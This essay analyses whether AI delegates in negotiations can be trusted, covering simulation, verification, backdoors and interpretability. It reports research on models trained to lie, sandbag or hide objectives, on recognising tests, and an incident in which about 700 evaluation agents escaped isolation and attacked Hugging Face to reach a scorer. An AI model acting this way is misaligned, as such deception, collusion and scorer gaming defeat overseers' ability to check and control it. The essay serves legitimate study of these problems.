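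If a simulation costs c thousand dollars, Bobble's AI defects c percent of the time and Alice expects 25 − 1.25c, so the arrangement helps her only if c is below 20. When simulation is cheaper, Bobble's AI defects less often, but Alice still simulates five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a similar result holds more generally when the only obstacle is a lack of trust. This means that both players would gain if the simulated player could bind itself to an action. In such games, if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and a technical condition about ties holds, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble's AI usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating, still exists in the example.

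### Simulating an agent that randomises

This result assumes that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random choice. With a language model, Alice would more often learn only how likely each action is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can undo the benefit of simulation.

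In their version, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If his robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000, and if it defects, it steals the loan. A simulation costs $2,000 and reveals the probability p that the robot will cooperate. In thousands of dollars, Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

which is positive when p is above 83.3 percent. Suppose Bob was going to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. The same reasoning takes him all the way down to 83.3 percent. At that point Alice gains nothing by trusting the robot, so she can't recover the $2,000 and has no reason to simulate. Without simulation, Bob's robot defects, and Alice walks out.

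The paper proves that in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, this kind of simulation can't introduce an equilibrium that is better for both players. It can in some other games, such as one where Alice can also trust Bob partially and the robot can't tell how far she trusts it. Partial trust gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses only 25 if it defects. If p falls below about 88 percent, Alice prefers partial trust and Bob earns less, so he has a reason to keep p at 88 percent. Full trust then still gives Alice about 5.9, which is more than the simulation costs. The resulting equilibrium includes an occasional robot that always defects, but both players are better off.

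Alice has difficulty in the basic game partly because she can't commit. Once she has run the simulation, she accepts any robot that is even slightly better than nothing. In a program game, her program could refuse every robot that cooperates less than 99 percent of the time, and Bob would have to take this rule into account. The negative result is therefore most worrying when Alice can inspect Bob's delegate but Bob can't inspect hers.

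### Would a shared seed help?

Bob could remove the uncertainty by giving Alice the sampling seed. If the server also produces the same output every time it runs with the same input and seed, Alice can simulate the delegate to find out what it will do this time. The more favourable result from 2023 then applies again.

Alice needs the seed itself before she acts. If Bob gives her only a hash and reveals the seed afterwards, she can check that he didn't change it, but she can't use it beforehand to predict what the delegate will do. Bob could pick a seed that makes the delegate defect, but Alice would see this in her simulation and withdraw.

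Revealing the seed can hurt Bob. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random. Alice gains nothing from learning only the probabilities, but if she can predict the random numbers, she wins every time. In a negotiation, she could test different wordings of a threat in simulation and send one that works. If the delegate gives in to each wording independently with probability 0.1, Alice has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that works in twenty tries.

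Bob could prevent this by making Alice commit to her message before he reveals the seed. They could also generate the seed together from numbers each has already committed to, so neither controls it. But then Alice has to be free to withdraw after the simulation, or learning the result doesn't help her.

### Simulations within simulations

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different arrangement, in which the agents together watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game before they act. The simulated agents have first watched a simulation of their own, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, there is a small chance at each level, say 1 percent, that the device does not run another simulation.

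A single simulation wouldn't be enough to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have seen a simulation would know that they are the real ones and that nobody will react to their choice, so they would defect. With nested simulations, each agent has to consider that it may be in a simulation that others are watching.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a lower level. Let p be the probability that the device runs another simulation. An agent that is about to act is then the real one with probability 1 − p. If it defects, it gets 3 if it is real. Otherwise the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so the real outcome is 0. With the payoffs used throughout, cooperating is at least as good when

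2 ≥ 3(1 − p)

so p has to be at least one third. At p = 0.99, defecting yields 0.03 on average and cooperating yields 2.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with p as the weight of each round relative to the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Known results about repeated games therefore carry over, including a folk theorem that holds for any number of players. The unfair equilibria also carry over, as does the problem that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels if everyone knows the maximum number of rounds. At p = 0.99 the device runs 99 simulations on average, which is a lot if each one is a negotiation between two language models.

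One advantage is that Alice and Bob don't have to show each other anything. They can give their agents to a third party they both trust to run the simulations. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that this would work for a simple task such as deciding how much to donate to a charity, where each agent is a program that takes a list of numbers and outputs an amount. If the agents had to log in to their owners' bank accounts to donate, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. It would be harder still to build a convincing simulation for an agent that reads email and searches the web.

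### Proving things about a network

DupocBot needs a proof of what its opponent will do. For one fixed prompt and seed, a complete record of the model's computation is such a proof, though a very long one. Such a record doesn't help if the opponent is also searching for a proof, or if Alice wants to know how the delegate would respond to any threat she might make. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of twenty tokens, so nobody can check them one by one.

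Formal verification tools can cover many inputs at once. In 2022, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The task was to prove that slightly changing some of the pixels in a given image couldn't change the classification. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is about 1,700 times as large as that classifier. The property proved in the competition is also much weaker than what Alice needs, because it concerns only slight variations of one input. It is easy to write as a formula, whereas it's not clear what formula would capture "treats a threat to burn money like a threat to run advertisements" for every message in which someone might make such a threat.

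In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a more global property on much smaller networks. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on how often the networks get it right. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with how many numbers the network compares. Shorter proofs required understanding how the network does the task, and usually gave weaker bounds. A major difficulty was noise in the weights with no apparent structure, because small errors from many parts of the network add up in the proof.

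Better theorem provers would help find proofs, but only where reasonably short ones exist. Training doesn't select for networks that are easy to prove things about, so there may be no proof within DupocBot's search limit that a delegate cooperates, even if it reliably does.

The scaffold is ordinary code, so it's easier to prove things about it than about the weights. If the scaffold blocks every payment above $100, Alice can verify that limit without knowing anything about the weights. A scaffold could also contain a short cooperative program and call the model only for other tasks. This works when the cooperative action is simple enough to write into code, but not when the model has to judge what counts as cooperating.

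### Planted behaviour that nobody can find

There is also a theoretical limit on what Alice could learn from the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers a dishonest developer who trains a classifier for a customer and adds a backdoor to it. The backdoor makes the classifier give an output of the developer's choice whenever the input contains a secret signal.

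Their first construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can query the model but not inspect it. It uses digital signatures, which only someone with a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks the input for a hidden valid signature and behaves normally if there is none. If nobody can forge signatures, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who examined the network might still notice the part that checks signatures.

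The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete network and its training data. For every efficient test T,

| Pr[T(clean model) = 1] − Pr[T(backdoored model) = 1] |

is negligible, so no such test does noticeably better than guessing. This theorem covers a method called random Fourier features, in which the developer draws the first layer at random and trains only what comes after it. The dishonest developer draws the first layer from a slightly different distribution, and otherwise trains the model honestly. Telling the distributions apart would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it. The paper has a similar result for a simple type of network with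 one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

The stronger theorem shows that someone with complete access to a network may still be unable to find out how it will behave. It doesn't cover transformers whose developers train all the layers, and it doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable or that any deployed model has one. A developer could also rule out the backdoor in the theorem by drawing the random numbers in a way that others can check.

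In the program game, a backdoor of this kind is close to an undetectable deviation. Bob could submit a delegate that cooperates in all of Alice's tests but defects when a secret phrase appears in its prompt. He would still have to get the phrase into the real interaction, which is harder if Alice can see or control everything the delegate reads. Even then, the phrase could look like an ordinary product code or a harmless expression.

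### Who gets to see the weights

Bob often can't give Alice the weights because he doesn't have them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret from customers like him. Other developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of many of their models. If Bob's delegate runs on one of these models, Alice can download the weights herself, and Bob has to disclose only what he has added, such as fine-tuning, a system prompt, a scaffold or notes.

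With a closed model, Alice may still be able to run the delegate without seeing its weights, if Bob gives her the prompt and the scaffold and she uses them with the same model as a paying customer. She has to rely on the developer to serve both of them the same version. She can't control the batch size or the saved results on the server, so she gets samples of the delegate's behaviour instead of an exact replay. She also has to check that the delegate she tested is the one she will deal with. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the other side might supply fake code, or change the code after sharing it.

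Disclosure also has disadvantages for Bob. If his prompt tells the delegate to accept any offer above $80,000, Alice will offer $80,001. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which easy simulation harms both sides. Two people could start a successful business together, and one of them would then pick a password to protect her share of the profits. If her partner can simulate her, he can learn the password and steal the money. She expects this, so she declines to start the business. If the simulation can't predict her random choices, it reveals only that she picks the password at random, and her money is safe.

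Kovarik and colleagues think that agents could often cooperate without disclosing everything, much as people can show that they don't plan a betrayal without giving away their bank passwords. Deciding what to leave out is harder with a neural network, because no single part of the weights contains the bargaining strategy. Bob may want to show only that his delegate treats two kinds of threat alike. But if Alice has a working copy of the delegate, she can also look for the threats it is most likely to give in to, and Bob can't know how many she has tried.

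## Can interpretability show what a model will do?

Alice can run Bob's delegate as often as she likes, but she learns only how it responds to the messages she has tried. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network like the delegate's. Such an explanation might tell her more, because the same network will process the message she finally sends.

Alice needs to predict what the delegate will do in this negotiation, given the prompt and notes it has that day. For a safe Pareto improvement, she also needs to predict what it would have done in other circumstances, such as what it would have demanded if she had refused to take part. Bob or the company that trained the model might want to mislead her, so her predictions have to be reliable even if they try. Developers do much of the interpretability research to find faults in their own models, and reliability against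 deliberate deception by a model's suppliers gets the least testing.

### Probes, features and translations

A model's weights stay the same while it runs, but each token produces a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. To build one for lies, researchers collect honest and false answers from a model, record the activations h at one layer for each answer, and fit numbers w and b so that the score

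w · h + b

is high for lies and low for honest answers. They then choose a threshold, such as the score that only 1 percent of honest answers exceed. Probes are cheap to run because the model computes the activations anyway. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that they detect correlations, not causes. If the false answers in the training examples also happened to be longer, the probe may only have learned to recognise long answers.

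Tracing features takes more work but can reveal causes. Researchers train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, then turn it up or down to see whether the output changes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this with 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. Features responding to harm interacted with a feature linked to refusal, which reduced the flow of information from the correct option to the answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 percent. Alice would like an explanation of this kind,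 but these researchers already knew which behaviour to explain, and the answers were one letter long.

If Bob has fine-tuned an open model, she could start by looking at what he changed. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that first selects the features whose activity changes most after a problematic fine-tuning.

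A newer approach turns activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructions score between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

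The descriptions have some connection to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the new text, and shifted the model's own activation in that direction. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Descriptions can be wrong, and one quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading them for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means. Describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so the method requires too much compute to use on every token of a long transcript.

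### Lie detectors

Suppose Alice asks the delegate whether it has instructions to break the deal, and it says no. She wants to know whether it is lying, which in this research means saying something that the model itself represents as false.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One fabricates citations on AI safety, another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and each denies its behaviour when asked. A model trained to say false things may not represent them as false, so the researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

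Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie. On models trained to lie, the medians fell to 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the lies, which gave it an advantage. They also found a mistake in how an influential earlier study had set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught, at a nominal 1 percent false alarm rate, from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent. They conclude that current methods are far from supporting high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

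A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better on seven of the same models and one of their own. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, and some of these probes read several layers and many tokens at once. They tested how well the probes could tell each model's false denials of the goal it had from its true denials of goals it didn't have. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best probes in the earlier study had reached 0.75 on the trained liars. The new probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths.

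A much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probability of a reply admitting a lie with that of a reply denying it. For models like these, someone who can see output probabilities may not need the activations.

The eighth model steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and behaves normally with customers on the free tier. The system prompt specifies the customer's tier. At a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials under the enterprise prompt but only 2 percent of the same denials under the free-tier prompt. The low rate may not be an error, because the model doesn't pursue the goal under the free-tier prompt and may not represent itself as having it. But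 if Alice examined the delegate under the free-tier prompt and then negotiated with it under the enterprise prompt, her detection rate q would be 0.02 instead of 0.94. That is no higher than her false alarm rate f, so cooperation would no longer be worthwhile.

Probes can also catch an agent while it is misbehaving. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 simulated scenarios in which some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and recorded the probe's score. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. This method detects a deviation only after it has started, which is too late if the deviation is a single payment that Alice can't reverse. False alarms also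 become more likely over many steps. If a probe wrongly flags 1 percent of honest steps, and its errors are independent, an honest delegate has about a 40 percent chance of being flagged at least once in 50 steps.

Alice can't collect examples of Bob's delegate betraying her, so she would have to rely on a probe trained on something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites one study in which probes scored 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception, and another in which they averaged 0.376 on unfamiliar kinds of input. The second study covered four models that had been further trained by reinforcement learning, which never targeted the probes. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to get the ranking backwards.

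An experiment in the same paper suggests how this happens. Probes trained only on compliant cases scored close to zero on deceptive ones at the model's final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of both scored 1.000. So the activations distinguished true answers from false ones, but the probes trained only on compliant cases tracked something that matches the truth only when the model complies.

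### Searching for a hidden objective

To use a lie detector, Alice has to ask the model a question, and she may not know what to ask. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), measures how well an investigator can find a hidden behaviour without being told what it is. The researchers made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to admit its behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

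Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Adding the best tool, which used another language model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. None of the tools that examined the model's internals did nearly as well. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the most effective training against confession. One reason is that they produced false leads. For example, changing a model's activations to make it more honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

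Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier contest, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a single model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, the team that failed had only ordinary API access, which is what Alice would have as a paying customer. Anthropic later gave the same kind of task to automated auditors. Those that could read natural-language descriptions of the model's activations found its hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, without seeing any of the data that had produced it. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

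At these rates, a clean audit should reassure Alice only a little. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the delegate has a hidden objective, and that audits never raise false alarms. If the audit would find a hidden objective 58 percent of the time but finds nothing, her estimate should fall from 50 to 30 percent. If it would find one only 15 percent of the time, her estimate should fall to 46 percent. The assumption of no false alarms is unsupported, because every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark can't supply a false alarm rate.

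### What the developers' own teams expect

Alice wouldn't have to search if she had a full explanation of the network, which Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards for years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic is beginning to base production monitors on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Alice would have to rely on them more than Anthropic does, because Anthropic can check a suspicious reading against the training data and she can't.

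Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they were disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work. They thought most techniques struggled with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. A negotiating delegate may involve all of these.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In improved image models, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, and Cammarata thinks most neurons can now be understood even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, a full explanation may be much closer than the two teams' decisions suggest.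 However, knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing what they will all do together in a future negotiation.

### When a model recognises a test

Until someone can explain the whole network, Alice has to infer how the delegate will behave in the real negotiation from how it behaves in tests. That inference is weaker if the model can distinguish tests from the real negotiation.

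Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs where it chose not to, its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but the description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs that it recognised the test 16 percent of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a common set of coding problems, and below 1 percent in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

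Suppose the delegate always cooperates in tests it recognises, which make up a share t of the total, and cooperates in a share r of the others. Alice then observes cooperation in

t + (1 − t)r

of her tests, but the real negotiation resembles the tests it doesn't recognise, so she wants to know r. If she observes 90 percent cooperation and t is 0.26, r is about 86 percent, and the tests have misled her only slightly. If t is 0.8, r is 50 percent. This is the worst case, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. Anthropic's percentages measure how often models recognise tests, not how much it changes what they do.

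Nobody can check these measurements directly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of recognition became rarer when they rewrote test inputs to be more realistic, as we would expect if the method works. Alice could use such measurements to discard the tests that the delegate seems to have recognised, even if she can't use them to predict what it will do in the negotiation.

She can depend less and less on the model to write down its suspicions. Lindsey cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

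### Checking a single commitment

Alice doesn't need to understand the whole model to check whether it will keep one promise. AuditBench gives some support to the idea that this narrower task is easier. One of its models hard-coded the answers to programming tests. An interpretability tool found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the investigating agents kept asking generic questions about code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with finding the right one. Alice already has her hypothesis because she knows what Bob has promised.

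A narrower question can also reduce false alarms. In long runs of coding tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues got too many false alarms when they asked the agent whether it had done anything wrong, so they asked about actions towards a hidden side task instead. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal for another specific behaviour, gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has an interest in this conclusion, but one well-defined behaviour plausibly leaves a more consistent trace than dishonesty in general.

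Keeping a promise may be less well defined than it sounds. Bob's promise about burnt money has to hold no matter what prompt and notes the delegate has when Alice's threat arrives. In the Bird Labs model, one line of the system prompt can determine whether a probe finds anything.

A promise also concerns the future, whereas a lie detector measures what the model represents as true now. The delegate could promise sincerely and still give a different answer under pressure next week. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that probes can be only as accurate as the model's own beliefs. On the model that underperforms at maths, their probe had an AUROC of only 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the model underperforming. They think the model may not have represented itself as having the goal of underperforming until then. Cooney and colleagues likewise think training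 could produce a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it honestly.

They also didn't test their detectors against anyone trying to defeat them, and they say that high-confidence claims may require such a test. Alice's counterpart may be trying to defeat any detector she uses.

These objections are weakest for a single decision that the delegate makes soon, under a prompt Alice has seen, and strongest for a standing policy such as a surrogate goal. For a standing policy, though, the agent's design can reduce the problem. In the three-call scaffold that Oesterheld and colleagues built, the deciding call receives an ordinary threat either way, so Alice doesn't have to find out whether the model treats the two threats alike. She has to check that Bob will use this scaffold, and that the earlier calls recognise her threat and rewrite it faithfully.

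## Is a deployed language model one player or many?

Suppose the copy of Bob's delegate that Alice examines passes her checks and promises to treat her two threats alike. The promise helps her only if the copy that receives her real threat keeps it. This problem doesn't arise in a program game, because the same player chooses the program, receives the payoff and is bound by what the program does. With a deployed language model, different parties can fill these roles.

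### Who could be the player?

The player could be one of the parties behind Bob's delegate: the developer that trained the model, Bob's firm, which deployed it and wrote the system prompt and the scaffold, or the user, if there is one, such as an employee who types in the day's task. The player could also be something in the software: the weights, one instance, a team of instances with its scaffold, or a persona. A persona is a character that a model takes on because of its training or its prompt, such as a hard bargainer.

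| Candidate | Who chooses the program | Who bears the payoff | Whom a commitment binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, by training the model | The developer, through revenue, fines and reputation | Every instance of that model version, as far as the training works |
| Deploying firm | The firm, by picking a model and writing the prompt and scaffold | The firm | The instances it runs, until it edits the prompt or scaffold |
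| User | The user, within limits set by the firm | The user or the user's employer | The instances working on that user's task |
| Weights | The developer | Nobody, since a file has nothing to lose | Every instance that runs on them, whoever deploys it |
| Persona | Whoever wrote the prompt or chose the training data | Nobody directly | The instances in which the persona is active |
| Instance | Whoever wrote its prompt | Its principal | Itself, while the promise stays in its context |
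| Team with its scaffold | The firm | The firm | Every action that has to pass through the scaffold |

The deploying firm fits the definition of a player best, because it picks the program and gains or loses from the result. The weights fit badly, because they would be on both sides of the negotiation if Alice's and Bob's delegates ran on the same model. A persona can be hard to identify, since one line of the system prompt could switch the Bird Labs model's hidden goal on or off.

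Philosophers disagree about this too. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses a view on which the unit is roughly one conversation with one model, so switching models ends that unit even if the user sees the same conversation continue. Another view groups all the stretches in which a model shows the same persona, which works only if personas are distinct and stable enough to count. An account that treats AI systems as artifacts may suit Alice better. It counts two systems as the same if they are equally trustworthy in the same contexts, whatever they physically run on.

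### A promise that doesn't carry over

On Monday, one instance of Bob's delegate agrees with Alice that Bob's shop won't cut its prices this year, and in return she cancels her advertisements. On Tuesday, a second instance, prompted to win back lost customers, cuts prices by a fifth. Neither instance has lied, because although both run on the same weights, the second was never told about the promise.

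Saving the promise in a shared file wouldn't be enough. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that part of an agent's identity can constrain its next action only if it is in the agent's active context. In the paper's example, an agent's duty to protect privacy has an effect only if, say, the system prompt or a retrieved document mentions it. Bob's scaffold therefore has to put Monday's promise into every prompt where prices might come up. Even then, Tuesday's instance has two conflicting instructions and may follow the wrong one. If each of 20 instances keeps the promise with probability 0.99, independently of the others, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one breaks it.

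In June, the developer replaces the model. The successor reads the same note, but decides that a discount voucher isn't a price cut. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models partly by having them play against the same fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, and found that cooperation differed between providers and between generations of models. Alice may therefore have learned little about the new model by testing the old one. A line of code in the scaffold that rejects any lower price would still work after the change, although Bob could delete it.

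### Playing against a copy

Two instances can make the same choice and still be two players. Suppose an instance in the Prisoner's Dilemma learns that its copy has already cooperated and can't change its move. Defecting would give the instance 3 and the copy −1, while cooperating would give each of them 2. If the instance cares only about its own payoff, it defects, even if it would have cooperated before it learned the copy's move. If it counts the copy's payoff as its own, it cooperates, because the total is then 4 rather than 2. The two instances act as one player only in the second case.

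The models that Kundu and colleagues tested mostly reasoned like separate players. Their written reasoning regularly cited maximising their own payoff and seldom cited the total for both sides. At high similarity scores, up to 96 percent of this reasoning included the argument that similar reasoners will choose alike. Kundu and colleagues also cite a workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that cooperation depends more on whether models expect to share the other's reasoning than on whether they are the same model.

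Two delegates for different principals will rarely be exact copies, if only because their prompts differ. Near-copies can be good enough in pairs, but the guarantee weakens quickly in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues consider n players who all use the same strategy, each believing that any other player would follow a change of strategy with probability b. In an equilibrium based on such beliefs, each player's payoff falls short of what the best shared strategy would give by at most

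R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

where R is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With b = 0.99, the possible loss is 1 percent of that range for two players and 63 percent for a hundred. The group may do better than this, but the theorem no longer promises much.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) examines how models play when they merely believe that they face themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A single player controlling both sides would always put in everything, which gives each side 16 points a round instead of the 10 it gets when neither side contributes.

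Telling a model that it is playing itself can change how much it contributes, but the direction of the change depends on the prompt. When both players' prompts asked them to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if it was told it was playing GPT-4o than if it was told it was playing "another AI agent". When its prompt asked it to maximise its own payoff and its opponent's prompt was neutral, it contributed about 2.2 points more if told it was playing GPT-4o. Its actual opponent in both cases was Claude Sonnet 4. In a second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning, and none of GPT-4o's average differences reached a full point.

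The word used for a copy can also matter. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three recent models in a simulated environment where instances earn credits to pay for their upkeep and shut down permanently if they run out. Some instances learned that the other model was their "own continuation", and others learned that it was "a fork" of them. Both descriptions specified the same weights and context.

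GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for either kind of copy, a continuation or a fork, as highly as its own. It often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. When the prompt described a training evaluation that would reward each model's average credits over many runs, it became much less generous, even to its copies, although a policy of helping copies would have been especially useful there. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone and favored its copies mainly in this evaluation setting. Perrault and Wilder caution that these dispositions can change dramatically with the framing, so the results may not carry over to other situations.

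They also distinguish between two reasons a model might help copies of itself. A model that helps because it cares about its group should keep helping when their rewards conflict, but one that helps because the copies share its goals should stop. This matters for Alice and Bob. If two delegates run on the same weights and are prompted to win for opposite sides, whether they still help each other would show which kind of model they run on.

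There is better evidence that similar models coordinate easily. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself. In one game, a player had to guess the other's secret word from its first letter and a one-word hint. Cooperation increased when the models were more alike internally. But easy coordination doesn't show that models share goals. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents with a cooperative objective withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves. Terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" appeared 373 times in the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 across 45 runs. Such reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of causing it, but these agents hardly behaved like parts of one player.

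### Seven hundred agents

The largest known case of instances acting together happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluator METR. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 percent of those involved were instances of one research model.

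The agents coordinated remarkably well. They handed their notes to newcomers, divided up the work and often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense, possibly because they ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to free-ride. Some agents risked ruining their own task, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others. Duclaux and colleagues describe this as cooperation that appeared individually irrational.

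The sacrifice looks less irrational in the transcripts. Many of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of a passing score, so they had little left to give up. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another dropped a risky experiment because the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit.

The agents also had separate names, tasks and budgets, and they bargained with each other over promises. One agent agreed to run an experiment that would probably end its chances, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to "honor commit", and it apparently decided to go ahead. A single player wouldn't have to hold itself to a promise in this way. The agents introduced holds and vetoes for shared resources, but didn't always respect them. After one agent accidentally posted under another's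 name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 eventually published signing keys. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about how it worked, and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the collective. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, so other deployed models may not act this way. The evidence fits an alliance with a common interest better than it fits one player. Alice can't assume that a promise from one agent binds the others, but she should expect them to share whatever she tells any of them.

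### Firms and states have many members too

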